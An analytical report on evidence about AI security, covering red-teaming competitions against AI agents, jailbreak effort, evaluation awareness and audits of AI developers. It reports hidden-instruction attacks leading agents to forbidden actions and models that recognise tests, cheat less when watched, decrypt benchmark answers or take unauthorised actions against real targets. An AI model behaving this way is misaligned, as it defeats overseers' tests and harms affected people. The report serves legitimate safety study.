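Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals online about attacks on machine learning. They recruited participants through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni. Five of the 12 had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects at work. Because the sample is so small, this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to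 72%.

The researchers also report that people with a background in security were more concerned about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. These statistics are fragile because the researchers ran six tests on the same 12 people, and only one result, which they attribute to education in privacy, would survive the usual correction for multiple tests. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, leaving two for comparison. Still, the pattern matches the answers about safe mode, where the security specialists were the hardest to reassure. Kakkad and colleagues cite earlier interviews with 28 organisations, in which most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems.

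About two-thirds of their participants expected security practices to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance. Training alone will not remove this obstacle, because developers who believe a defence will make their product worse have a reason to leave it out even if they know how to install it. A security team that wants it adopted should measure the loss of accuracy and show developers the result.

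Several published designs would take a system to the fourth level automatically. Nirujan and colleagues describe one in which software checks the evidence at each stage of development and blocks a model's release if a required test result is missing. A failed test then changes the release decision without anyone having to argue for it. However, few of the 44 studies demonstrate long-term use in production.

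The review may make the field look better than it is, because it included only studies that proposed or examined a working method. Another team could also reasonably have chosen a different set of studies. When two reviewers decided which of 455 full texts qualified, their agreement was only 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion.

### Adoption and the number of incidents

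No study of AI systems appears to have shown that organisations which adopt more security controls suffer fewer incidents. There are good reasons to expect that they would. For example, a thief who can't log in can't copy a model's weights in the ordinary way. But reasoning about one control doesn't show that adoption, as companies practise and report it, reduces harm.

IBM's figures come closest to such evidence, but they are easy to misread. In the 2026 study, 21% of organisations reported a breach involving an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls on their AI. In the whole sample, 40% had access controls on AI models and data. Taken at face value, these percentages imply that about 4% of organisations with access controls (10 of 241) had an AI-related breach, compared with 32% of those without them (116 of 361).

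The calculation of an eightfold difference relies on both questions using "access controls" in the same sense, and they may not have. A company whose login system an attacker has just got past could say that it had access controls but not proper ones, and it would then count as having them in one figure and lacking them in the other. People also judge a control more harshly after it has failed. The comparison also leaves out organisations whose controls kept all attackers out, because the study included only those that had suffered some kind of breach.

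IBM links identity and access management to breach costs about $225,600 below the average. This figure doesn't measure whether such controls make a breach less likely. IBM analysed each factor separately, so the saving could come from other things that well-run companies do.

Changes over time are no better as evidence. IBM (2025) put the share of breached organisations with an AI-related breach at 13%, and a year later it was 21%. Red-teaming rose from 22% to 25% over the same period. Both figures can rise when companies use more AI, because they then have more systems to test and more for attackers to target, so the increases don't show that red-teaming causes breaches.

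The nearest comparison from conventional security is Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that certifies five basic technical controls, including firewalls, prompt software updates and restrictions on user accounts. When the government published an evaluation of the scheme in 2024, it cited insurance data in which organisations with these controls made 92% fewer claims than those without.

That is a large difference in an outcome that costs insurers money, which makes it better evidence than a survey of opinions. It still doesn't prove that the controls caused the whole reduction. Organisations choose whether to apply for a certificate, and those that do may already be more careful, or may differ in size or type of business. Insurance claims also leave out incidents that a company never noticed or chose not to claim for.

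The result applies only partly to AI. IBM found that many AI-related breaches began with familiar weaknesses, such as badly configured cloud services and vulnerable applications, and basic controls should help against those. But these controls would do little to stop a hidden instruction in a customer's email from reaching the retailer's assistant.

Cyber Essentials suggests how researchers could study AI security controls. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews an organisation's answers to a questionnaire. The higher grade, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on technical tests. A similar distinction for AI would separate companies that have installed a control from those that have also tested it. When selling a policy, an insurer could record the customer's level, its size and how much AI it uses, then compare customers' claims two or three years later.

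## Experiments that attack the safeguards

To find out whether a safeguard works, somebody has to try to get past it. Almost 2,000 people did so in March and April 2025, in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI. The competition's sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes it as the largest public red-teaming competition up to that time. Participants earned money for successful attacks and got immediate feedback, which made the competition more like a real attack than a fixed list of test prompts would be.

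### The competition against AI agents

The organisers built 44 scenarios, each with an agent that had a job, simulated tools and rules. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to obtain a record belonging to someone other than the current user. Another agent sold insulin at a legally capped price, and participants had to make it charge ten times the cap. Over about a month, participants made roughly 1.8 million attempts against 22 models from eight developers, without knowing which model they were attacking.

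An attempt counted as a success if the agent took the specific forbidden action described in the scenario. AI systems made the first judgement, and AISI's experts could review appeals. Participants had reason to appeal missed successes but not wrongly credited ones, so the published count may be slightly too high.

More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The competition's main measure divides successes by user sessions instead, which gives 12.7%. This rate is presumably higher because people often made several attempts in one session. Both figures are legitimate, but the success rates of two tests are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

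| Forbidden behaviour | Attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads | Attacker chats with the agent | Both kinds of attack together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing something the rules forbid | 36.8% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Leaking confidential information | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Producing forbidden content | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Adopting a harmful objective | Not tested | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Every behaviour combined | 27.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

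When attackers sought forbidden actions, hidden instructions succeeded almost nine times as often as direct chat. Some of that difference may arise because the two kinds of attack did not always use the same scenarios. Still, the retailer's assistant reads customers' emails and issues refunds, which puts it in the worst cell of the table, so testing it only through chat would probably miss most of the risk.

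The competition's most quoted result, a success rate of 100%, means that every model repeatedly broke its rules in every type of scenario it faced, not that every attack worked. Vassilev cites the competition as evidence of a "near perfect rate of success", which is correct for scenarios but far too high for individual attempts.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten to a hundred attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the results show the danger from proven attacks, not average ones. Because the number of attempts matters so much, a company that tried only one strong attack per scenario might wrongly conclude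 that its agent was safe in half of them.

### Larger and newer models

More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable on average, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities, yet attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. GPT-4.5, which Zou and colleagues describe as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, was not proportionally harder to attack. Results were similar when models were compared by release date. Giving a model more time to reason helped slightly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and hardly at all in another case.

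Anthropic's Claude models resisted best, which suggests that a developer's choices matter more than size alone. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses, so a customer that switches to the supplier's next model after a successful attack may still have the same weakness. All 22 models are old, and the attack success rates against them should not be used to describe the models on sale in December 2026. The finding that a newer model needs its own test is more likely to still hold.

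Published defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Zou and colleagues conclude that such attackers "continue to outpace safeguards" despite filters and special training.

### How much effort an attack takes

The time an attack takes is the useful measure of safeguards if skilled attackers can eventually break into every system. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). They could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

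AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 systems, but the 40-fold figure compares generations of models and does not establish a steady rise across the industry. The figure is also compatible with the competition's finding that greater capability adds little security, because a developer can make attacks harder by working on its safeguards.

A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to break may be strong enough for one product and far too weak for another. Few people would spend a day tricking the retailer's assistant into a £50 refund, but someone who wants help with a weapon might spend a month. Once one attacker finds a working method, others can copy it without repeating the work. Attackers can also automate the search, replacing their own hours with computing time, so a report should state how much of each the attack required.

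A test in which nobody succeeds gives only a minimum for the effort a successful attack requires. If testers find nothing in 100 hours, a comparable team would probably need more than 100 hours, but nobody knows whether it would need 110 or 10,000. AISI's comparison dates from 2025, so it does not show whether the required effort kept rising in 2026.

### What an informative attack test reports

A test report should state the attackers' effort and knowledge, because the same model could get different results depending on when it is tested. OpenAI's o3 joined the competition late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. The likely reason is that participants had already practiced on the other models for weeks.

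The report also has to identify which system was attacked. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A jailbreak test of one could therefore mislead readers about the other in those fields. Testers sometimes switch safeguards off to learn what a model can do. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it doesn't measure the protection customers receive. The retailer needs a test of the finished assistant, with its own instructions, filters and refund tool.

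The number of attacks a safeguard blocks means little without the number of harmless requests it refuses. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 messages a day, 20 of which are attacks. One filter stops 19 attacks and refuses 1% of harmless messages, or about 100 a day. A second stops all 20 and refuses 5%, or about 500. The second filter looks better if the report covers only attacks, but a retailer that refuses 500 harmless messages a day will soon loosen the filter or switch it off.

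A retest after a fix needs new attacks. Zou and colleagues intended to keep their 4,700 attacks private and refresh them through later competitions, so that developers could not simply fit their models to them. A retest should also repeat the harmless requests, because a developer can easily make an attack fail by having the model refuse everything that resembles it, and only the results on harmless requests will show those unnecessary refusals.

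The report should define what counts as a successful attack before the test begins. An agent that repeats a rude sentence and one that sends out a patient's record have both broken a rule, but both failures count equally in a single percentage.

### Two reports with the same success rate

Suppose the retailer commissions two tests of its assistant. In both, six of 300 attacks succeed, a rate of 2%. (The tests and figures are invented.)

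| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The rented model alone | The whole assistant, with filters and refund tool |
| Attacks | 300 drawn at random from a public collection | 300 attempts chosen by three specialists |
| Time | One afternoon, automated | Ten working days |
| Knowledge | None of the retailer's defences | Full description of the defences |
| Successes | Six unrelated attacks produced rude or off-topic replies | Six of the last eight attempts produced an unauthorised refund |
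| Harmless requests refused | Not measured | 1% |

The retailer can use Report A to estimate how the model handles attacks like those in the collection. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The report contains no evidence about refunds, because the model had no refund tool during the test, and none about an attacker who studies the defences first.

The 2% in Report B is not a useful estimate, because the specialists failed 292 times before they found a weakness, then exploited it in six of eight attempts. An attacker who knows that weakness might succeed about 75% of the time, though eight attempts are too few for a precise figure. The retailer should postpone the release, repair the weakness and ask the specialists to look for ways around the repair.

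Report B is also more encouraging than Report A. Three people who knew the defences took most of ten days to find a way in, and the filters rarely interfered with customers' use of the assistant. If the repair holds against new attacks, the retailer will have reasonable evidence that its assistant can withstand a fairly determined attacker. Report A's test could not provide that evidence, however often the retailer ran it.

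### Models that recognise tests

Attack tests rely on the system behaving the same way under test as in use. Conventional software usually does, unless someone has programmed it to behave differently when tested. Advanced AI models can often infer from their input that they are probably being tested, and this sometimes changes how they act.

Claude Mythos 5.2 shows the difficulty. Anthropic rates the model's risk from misalignment, or behaviour its developers did not intend, as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. But Anthropic's investigations found that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were more aware of their situation than its other recent models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company acknowledges that a model's awareness of tests affects the company's confidence in that model's safety.

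AISI then published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which examines how well overseers can still tell what AI agents are doing. In one test before release, a version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

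Anthropic's own audits found a lower figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, cheema reports. AISI's figure counts episodes in which the model considered the possibility of a test. For Anthropic's figure, investigators examined the model's internal workings, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. The 43% is more worrying because a model can consider that possibility without changing its behaviour, but it does not measure whether the choices became better or worse. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of this effect.

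Other developers' models recognise tests as well. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. Recognising a capability test in this way makes a model look more able than it is, and recognising a safety test could make it look better behaved.

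### Does recognition change behaviour?

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they tended to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the large effect comes from a single task. If the effect holds more widely, a test that makes its purpose obvious could underestimate cheating nearly fivefold for the newer model and hardly at all for the older one. Comparing the two would then exaggerate the newer model's improvement.

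Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

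Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling the agent only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective shifted the results substantially, and naming an incorrect one shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added sentence told the model that its behaviour was being measured, not just that it was being tested. This is a guess, because the models and tasks differed.

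Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested in follow-up work on an AISI cybersecurity test. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible explanations are improved training and awareness of the test, and both could be partly true. The cause affects how much credit a new model deserves, because customers should see the improvement in ordinary use if it came from training, but may see much less of it if the models merely recognised the test.

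### From test results to real use

A short calculation shows how wide the uncertainty can become. Let *a* be the rate of bad behaviour when a model considers that it may be in a test, and *u* the rate when it does not. If the model considers this in 96% of scenarios, the rate that testers observe is:

observed rate = 0.96*a* + 0.04*u*

Suppose testers observe bad behaviour in 3% of scenarios. If suspicion makes no difference, *u* is also 3%, but if the model never misbehaves when suspicious, *u* is 0.03 ÷ 0.04, or 75%. The 3% is invented, so this is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, but it shows that a low rate in tests does not rule out a high rate when the model suspects nothing.

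Testers can narrow the range by reporting results separately for episodes with and without signs of suspicion, but they will need many more episodes. Of 1,000 scenarios, only 40 would show no signs of suspicion. Even if the model never misbehaved in those 40, the 95% upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour would be about 7%. Those 40 may also be unusual in other ways, and a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

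During AISI's cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that its justifications for this belief were invalid. In their simulated versions of the test, the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model believes that nothing is real.

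A good result deserves more caution, especially if the model had obvious clues that it was being tested. One remedy is to compare the model's behavior in tests and in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen do, and OpenAI has started to track the difference directly. *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI combines fixed tests, monitoring in training and deployment, and adversarial audits, and where each falls short. The retailer could do something similar on a small scale by building its tests from real customer emails, with names removed, and checking whether the assistant handles similar live emails the same way.

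Results from tests of controls outside the model generalise more easily. For example, the retailer's payment software applies the £50 refund limit whether or not the model treats the situation as a test.

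## Outside assessments of AI developers

A retailer that uses another company's model in its assistant can test the assistant, but it cannot inspect the servers that store the model's weights or check how many of the developer's employees can copy them. It has to rely on the developer's own account or on an outside assessor who has examined these things.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most third-party assessments of AI developers use only public information and products that anyone can try. Developers that grant more access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published.

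| Assessor | Usual access | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who grade policies | Published documents | Whether the developer has committed itself to a measure |
| Government institutes such as AISI | Models before release, by agreement | How the model and its safeguards respond to attack |
| Private evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models | Whatever the contract allows | The questions in the contract |
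| Certification bodies | Internal records within the certificate's scope | Whether the management system meets the standard |

### Scores for frontier safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards those capabilities trigger. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, graded the twelve frameworks published by then.

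The researchers used 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion at 0% (no mention), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% (the highest possible standard). A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Within each group, the researchers weighted the criteria by their own view of what matters most.

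| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
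| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, drawn from industries that have had decades to develop their practices, so a score below 50% is not a failing mark. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already achieved. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined framework would score 75% and the median is 20%. Most developers could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices from each other's frameworks.

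The order of the developers is less reliable. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point only because of its governance score. On the average of the other three groups, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 29%. Rating a criterion "moderately addressed" instead of "partially addressed" changes its score by 25 points, so small differences in the totals mean little.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The score may be deserved, but a framework is likely to do well on criteria from an organisation that helped to draft it.

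### How security measures scored

The study grades security on two sets of criteria. The first covers how secure a model's weights must be once the model reaches a given level of danger, and the second covers the measures that would achieve that security. Several developers did well on one set and badly on the other.

Meta scored 75% for its security target and 10% for its security measures. At its critical level, for example, only a small number of experts may have access to the model. OpenAI scored 40% for its measures but 10% for its target, because it declined to state how much security would be enough. G42 had the highest target score, at 90%, and Google DeepMind scored 75% for tying its targets to RAND's security levels.

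Amazon had the highest score for security measures, 74%. Its framework describes them over almost three pages and names encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic 40%, and xAI and Naver 0%. Amazon is tied for sixth place overall, so a customer who picked a supplier by the overall ranking would pass over the company with the best-described security measures.

An auditor needs security measures to inspect, such as encryption, and a target for judging whether they are strong enough.

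The companies gave little evidence that their security measures meet their targets. Amazon scored highest, at 50%, because it verifies some of its measures mathematically. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 25% for testing theirs, and the other eight companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outside verification, and each scored 25% for it.

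None of the twelve developers set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, so anyone who runs attack tests on their models has no published limit to compare the results with. All twelve also scored zero on a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

### Grades for documents

The scores describe companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practices. A developer with excellent security would score badly if its policy were only two pages long, and a detailed policy would score well even if nobody followed it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them.

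The scores also do not measure the quality of a promised process. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could gain credit for third-party audits and then choose an auditor with too little expertise or independence.

Ratings that use other evidence give different results. AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' conduct and research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute their result to Meta's more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind's frequent use of discretionary wording. SaferAI's scores are useful to a customer who wants to know what a company has promised, but they are a poor guide to its overall safety record.

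The grades also go out of date quickly. SaferAI gave 34% to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### A proposal for deeper audits

In a January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors would also compare a company's systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

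The audit would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use. A test of one model can miss risks from the computers it runs on or from how managers make decisions. For example, a model that refuses every jailbreak can still have its weights stolen from a badly protected server.

Depending on the audit, auditors might interview staff and examine the model's internals, training processes, allocation of computing power and records of management decisions. Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access to this material, because an auditor's laptop could be stolen. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarize some material for auditors who are not allowed to see the original.

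The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI, by which they mean models no more than a year behind the best.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
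- AAL-3 takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the company's systems and processes more fully. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out deception by the company on any matter important enough to change the conclusion. It is not yet feasible either.

The contributors included people from more than 20 organisations, among them METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and the AI Underwriting Company, which helps offer a certification for AI agents. Some of these organisations could gain work if developers adopted the plan. That doesn't make the plan wrong, but developers who would pay for the audits may reasonably ask for evidence that each higher level is worth its cost.

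### One claim at four levels

The table applies the definitions to the earlier example's requirement that only eleven people and four automated services can read a model's weights and that nobody acting alone can export a copy.

| Level | What auditors might do | What they could conclude | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Read the access list the company supplies and try to log in to one named server without permission | The controls on that server match the claim and withstood the test | Whether other copies exist, or whether the list is complete |
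| AAL-2 | Interview administrators, inspect export records, and search backups and researchers' machines | The controls worked across the company during the period examined, on the evidence available | Whether someone hid a server or altered the records |
| AAL-3 | Collect records directly from the systems and trace every copy from training onwards | The claim holds without relying on the company's own account | Whether the company carefully staged what the auditors saw |
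| AAL-4 | Check the records against evidence the company could not forge | The company is not hiding anything that would change the verdict | Whether an intruder has taken a copy without anyone noticing |

AAL-4, the highest level, addresses the risk that a company is dishonest. But an honest company can also be wrong about its own security, so even AAL-4 would not prove that nobody has stolen the weights.

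An auditor's access to records affects what the audit finds. Suppose staff exported files from the secure network 200 times in six months, and one export lacked the second approval. An auditor who checks a random sample of 20 exports has a 90% chance of missing it. If five exports lacked the approval, the chance of missing all five is still about 59%. Sampling is adequate for finding a control that fails often, but a thief needs only one export. To check that every export had a second approval, the auditor should ask for the complete log and use software to compare every entry with the approvals.

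The time an audit needs depends mostly on the claim. Testers can try to log in to a server in an afternoon, but they need six months of records to show that a control operated for six months, so a company that did not keep them will have to wait. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, if the developer copies the weights to a new data centre in March, a report from February no longer supports the claim.

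### Government access before release

The United States has moved towards outside assessment through voluntary agreements. In an executive order on AI and cybersecurity signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026).

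An unpublished framework followed, and officials reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to Goryachev's (2026) personal blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. He reports that the threshold for testing is classified. If so, a customer who hears that the government did not test a model cannot tell whether the model fell below the threshold or the developer declined testing.

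Thirty days of access to a model is long enough for useful attack tests, since AISI's experts have found general jailbreaks within hours. But it is too short to observe how a company protects its weights over time, and it does not include the company's export logs. The company may also have used the model internally for weeks before the 30 days begin.

Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry oversees its own brokers.

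### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three of the companies had already disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. OpenAI's part in the intrusion at Hugging Face was the best known of these cases.

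The companies committed themselves to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. "An independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", in the wording that appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).
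4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with the findings.

This structure is sensible, and banks and other large companies use a similar one. But as worded, the third layer covers only whether the controls operate as intended, not whether they are well designed. If a developer intends to review its agents' logs once a month and does so, the auditor can report success, even though an agent could misbehave for four weeks before anyone noticed. The auditor would also have to assess whether the developer's plan is adequate.

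The four layers also leave out theft of model weights. The first covers what models can do and how they behave, and it mentions "cybersecurity" as a field in which models may be dangerous. A company could therefore meet the commitment with an audit that never examined who can copy its weights. The layers don't specify how much access the auditor gets either, so an assessment at AAL-1, or something weaker, might be enough.

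The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI.

| Date | What each company should have in place |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A team of its own to watch over model safety, an outside auditor under contract, and a public plan with dates for its technical controls |
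| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls and, if possible, a compliance review by independent members of its board |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and companies must hire them a month before the standards have to exist. Hiring them early could help if they point out that a draft standard is too vague to test. It could also tempt a company to have its auditor write the standard in January and assess it in June, and so judge its own work.

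### Who counts as an independent auditor?

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues that the accord has a critical gap because it does not settle who may conduct assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour, she argues. In one of her examples, a firm accepts a narrow scope, tests the controls and issues a favourable report, which customers then take for an endorsement of the whole system.

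Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from rules that favour accredited assessors. Anyone can check her main point against the accord's wording, whatever her interest, but her remedies need more scrutiny. Disclosing business relationships and stating what an assessment left out would take little effort. Compulsory accreditation could improve quality, but it could also exclude small research groups that are good at attacking models but would struggle to get accredited. Desai herself notes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither skill set automatically qualifies someone to assess everything.

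Brundage and colleagues go further on auditors' financial conflicts of interest. They would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, use standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and audit firms in either direction. They also want alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which the audited company pays the auditor. To oversee the auditors, they propose a non-profit that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies.

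The UK government's first step has been a plan to build a profession of AI assessors, set out in its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance. A group of professional bodies and other organisations is to draw up a voluntary code of ethics, followed by a description of the skills assessors need and the information they should be able to see. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. A code of ethics would give customers a standard to hold assessors to, but a voluntary code cannot force developers to give assessors access to their logs.

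For now, customers have to judge an assessor's independence case by case. SaferAI's disclosure about G42 is a good example, because readers can take it into account when they see the score. An assessor that had helped a developer without disclosing it would deserve much less trust, even if it reached the same conclusions.

### The case for voluntary commitments

The White House's accord with major AI developers creates no new legal requirements, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the accord morally binding and praised the companies for policing themselves. The vice president also defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

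Speed is the best argument for this approach. The companies went from signing the accord to agreeing dates in just over two months, while Congress remained deadlocked and the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems to the end of 2027. Voluntary commitments are also easier to revise than laws. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said technical progress had already made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. A law with detailed controls could become obsolete too.

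Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, with other questions still open. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that two signatories, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called it a start. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the signatories agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

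Trump also defended the accord by saying that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. This is a weak argument, because the accord's third layer depends on outsiders examining them.

Critics doubt that companies will keep promises that cost them money. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. When SaferAI did its study, twelve of the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks had done so, and six had not. That is better than sceptics might expect, but publishing a framework is much easier than letting an auditor search the company's backups.

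The accord also covers fewer companies than the Seoul commitments. All six signatories were among the twelve developers that SaferAI graded. Microsoft and Amazon, which had the two highest published scores for security measures, did not sign.

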